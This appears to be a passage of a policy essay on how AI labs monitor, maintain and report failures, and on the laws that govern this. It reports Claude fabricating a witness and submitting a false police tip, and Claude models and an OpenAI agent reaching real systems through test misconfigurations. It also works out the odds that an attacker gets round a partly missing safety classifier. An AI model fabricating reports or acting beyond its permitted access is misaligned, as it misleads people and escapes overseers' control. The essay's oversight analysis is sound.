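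On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

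Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police had not known about the tip until then, and found it in their records marked as spam, according to their statement in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

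The incomplete instructions were a design fault, and so was the model's readiness to invent a witness. The delay in finding the problem came from a gap in monitoring. A daily list of the forms Claude submitted to outside websites would have exposed the problem with little effort, as a list of the most frequently matched faces would have at Rite Aid. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The precaution is sensible, but it implies that the company had been running these tests without knowing whether the monitoring worked.

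Another incident went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Making one named person responsible for the network settings might have prevented it, since two organisations can easily misunderstand each other when each controls part of a system.

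Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. The transcripts had been in its records for about seven months, and it found the incident partly because METR had asked to see them. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious, which makes it less likely that a similar incident remains undiscovered.

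Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The same review found misconfigured test environments that models had used, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

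### Promises, evidence and silence

The table compares these documents with the promises made after the chatbot failures of 2025 and 2026. The last column covers only OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, because a framework written to satisfy the law binds a company more than a blog post does.

| Practice | Promise | Evidence since | OpenAI's legal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | OpenAI assigns decisions about dangerous capabilities | A misunderstanding with a partner left Anthropic's tests online | Names the responsible subsidiaries, but no owner for each product |
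| Review of prompts and settings | xAI, May 2025: no prompt changes without review. Anthropic, April 2026: broad tests of every prompt change | Old instructions returned to Grok within two months. Nothing yet shows whether Anthropic's tests work | Nothing |
| Gradual rollout | Anthropic, April 2026: for any change that might reduce intelligence | Its earlier practice of trying changes on small groups missed faults in 2025 | Nothing |
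| Continuous tests on live traffic | Anthropic, September 2025 | Probably kept: in 2026 it could rule out a server fault immediately | Monitoring after launch, mainly for severe risks |
| Checks that safeguards are running | OpenAI: research models stop if Control Room fails | No public test of this on customer services | Assesses how well safeguards work, not whether they are on |
| Fast rollback or halt | OpenAI: 35 seconds, for research | About 24 hours for ChatGPT in 2025, and over two hours for a research job in September 2026 | Response teams contain incidents, with no time limit |
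| Route for user reports | OpenAI and Anthropic both have one | Users supplied the examples that exposed Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026 | Lists user reports as a way of detecting incidents |
| Published postmortems | OpenAI: disclosure where possible and appropriate | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have published several. Meta's ranking report leaked | A retrospective if needed, with no promise to publish |

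Of the eight practices, user reports and postmortems have the best record, but both begin only after something has gone wrong. There is the least evidence for the practices that would stop a bad change from reaching people.

Like OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* set out dangerous capabilities and the safeguards for each. The companies' engineers have written things that give better evidence about maintenance. Google has published detailed guidance on on-call rotas, and Breck and colleagues' checklist recommends that teams practise rollback. Google therefore knows how to do this work, but that doesn't establish that its chatbot teams do it. Meta's engineers investigated their five-month ranking fault in some depth, but the public would have learned very little about it without the leak.

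xAI's promises have the weakest support, since neither the prompt reviews nor the round-the-clock monitoring that it promised in May 2025 prevented Grok's failure that July.

Disclosure has improved since then. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and the safety advisory group settles disagreements. An incident can qualify even if nobody was harmed, which matters because many maintenance failures are near misses. The company still chooses what is appropriate to disclose.

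Outside assessors could be more independent. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said outside researchers would get. Even with limited access, assessors could answer some simple questions, such as how often a safeguard has been off in the past year.

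### What the law requires after deployment

Some of the relevant laws apply to particular uses of AI, such as in medicine or criminal justice, whatever the model. Others apply only to developers of the most capable models.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring maintenance. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include tools that screen job applicants or estimate whether someone will reoffend. A provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, tell the provider about risks and keep its logs for at least six months.

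Article 73 covers reporting. A provider must tell the national authority about a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
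- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. That May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 can have little effect before then because they apply only to high-risk systems. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. A private company's existing system stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly, which is an odd result because it favours models that nobody has updated for years.

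Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty under the Act to track and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The EU's code of practice for these models adds reporting deadlines that range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 for most other serious harm, with five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

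California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform a suitable authority. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

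1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

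A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain types, such as an attack with a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework mentions 50 deaths but not serious injuries, though it gives this as an example of severe harm, not as a limit.

The duty to comply with one's own framework gives companies a reason to avoid specific commitments. A company that wrote "we release every prompt change gradually" would risk a penalty of up to $1 million if an engineer skipped a step, a risk it could avoid by writing nothing about prompts. This may be one reason why the frameworks cover evaluations at length and routine operations so little.

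New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York amended the law to follow California's closely, so its shorter reporting deadline matters more than any difference in what counts as an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, they will say little about practices the framework omits.

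The FDA's rules for medical devices deal with updates most directly. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would make regular retraining very slow. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will retrain, test and release each new version. Updates within the plan need no further application.

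This is roughly the process Anthropic promised for its system prompts, except that a regulator has approved the tests in advance. But the plan covers only changes that the manufacturer intends. When a hospital adopts a more sensitive troponin test, someone has to notice that the device's inputs have changed, even though the device itself hasn't.

### Testing the thresholds on Grok, Claude and OxRec

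Most of the failures described earlier happened before these laws applied, so the table shows whether the organisation would have had to report each one if all the rules had been in force.

| Failure | California | EU rules for general-purpose models | EU rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | No | Arguable | No |
| Claude's loss of quality, 2025 and 2026 | No | No | No |
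| Claude's false murder tip, July 2026 | No | Probably not | No |
| OxRec's swapped formulas, 2018 to 2025 | No | No | Arguable, once somebody knew |

Grok's posts aren't known to have killed or injured anyone, and they didn't involve weapons or loss of control, so California's law wouldn't apply. In Europe, the answer depends on whether the posts breached EU law that protects fundamental rights. A lawyer for the people Grok abused could cite European rules against inciting hatred, and xAI could answer that those rules bind governments and people rather than chatbots. The posts had already been widely read, so a confidential report 15 days later would have added only an explanation of what caused them.

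The Claude faults are an easier case because nobody has traced a serious injury or a large loss to them, though people lost time and money. California's law was in force during the second set of faults, in spring 2026, but nothing in the public account suggests that Anthropic had anything to report. If a hospital had built a high-risk system on Claude and a patient had been harmed, the duty to report would have fallen mainly on that system's provider, which might not have known that Claude was faulty at the time.

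The result is the same for the false tip, because these laws count only harm that occurred. The tip could have diverted detectives or put an innocent person under suspicion, but the spam filter stopped it. Even a stricter law wouldn't necessarily have shortened the 81 days, because deadlines usually run from when the company discovers an incident.

OxRec isn't a frontier model, so only the high-risk rules could apply, assuming that its statistical method counts as AI. Wrong risk scores could well affect rights to liberty and fair treatment. But the probation service didn't know about the fault for seven years, so it couldn't have reported it during that time. After inspectors told the service in July 2025, a report would have passed the information from one part of the government to another.

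The monitoring duty in Article 72 would have helped far more. An adequate plan for OxRec would have included checking the program against the published formula, which would have exposed the swap in 2018. Organisations can only report what monitoring has found, so reporting duties slightly favour those that don't monitor.

### Should the rules concentrate on catastrophes?

Frontier labs' frameworks and the state laws deliberately exclude most maintenance failures. For example, Anthropic limited its 2025 pilot risk report to ways its models' own actions could contribute to a catastrophe, and explicitly excluded problems such as sycophancy.

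There is a good case for this. An epidemic can't be undone, while a company can apologise for a bad week of coding help and refund its customers. Customers also punish ordinary faults without help from regulators, as when developers complained about Claude Code and Anthropic investigated. A duty to report every such fault would overwhelm the authorities, since Microsoft's cloud services alone recorded hundreds of thousands of incidents of all kinds. And the executives who have to approve a framework might give less attention to one that covered everything than to a short one about the worst risks.

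This argument is strongest for faults that hurt paying customers. It is weaker for Grok, which often harmed people who had never used it, and for any system that scores people who can't choose another supplier.

The more serious objection is that safeguards against catastrophes are also deployed software. A classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons depends on routers, settings and servers, like the model it protects. An engineer can switch it off by mistake, and the model's answers will look normal.

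Suppose a routing fault sends 0.8% of requests, the initial share in Anthropic's misrouting, to servers where this classifier isn't running. An ordinary user would almost never notice, but an attacker who repeats a forbidden question 100 times has a 55% chance of reaching an unprotected server at least once (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). If the routing is sticky, as Anthropic's was, the attacker's next questions will probably go to the same server.

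Several layers of protection help a great deal if they fail independently. If two classifiers are each missing from a different random 0.8% of requests, both are missing from about one request in 15,600, and the attacker's chance of sending at least one unchecked request in 100 attempts falls to 0.6%. If the same faulty setting removes both, the chance is 55% again. OpenAI's defence in depth therefore depends partly on whether one engineer's change can disable several layers at once, which can't be found out by evaluating the model.

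The calculation understates how hard the attacker's task is. A hundred attempts to get a dangerous question answered should attract attention, and OpenAI says it looks for suspicious patterns across several accounts. Building a weapon also takes much more than one answer. No published incident shows a maintenance failure helping anyone cause mass casualties.

In the 2026 incidents, ordinary configuration errors defeated the protections that labs rely on for their most capable models. Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake, and OpenAI's training agent got out through a badly configured DNS service. Both incidents happened in research or testing, where the labs are probably more alert to dangerous behaviour than to a routine change in a public product.

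The frameworks seem right to focus on catastrophic risk but wrong to treat change control as separate. They could include it without covering every chatbot fault. For each safeguard a company's safety argument depends on, the framework could state who is responsible for it, how often a test confirms it is running, what happens to requests when it isn't, and who must approve changes to it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out early guidelines for structured safety arguments, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

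The law could add a duty to report when such a safeguard has stopped working, even if nobody exploited the gap. American medical device makers must already file malfunction reports even when nobody was hurt. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and a company could repair the fault before the 15 days were up, which would reduce the risk of a report showing attackers where to look. It would be harder to decide how long a safeguard has to be off before a company must report it. A company should have to report a classifier that has been missing from 0.8% of traffic for a month, but not one that misses a few requests while a server restarts.
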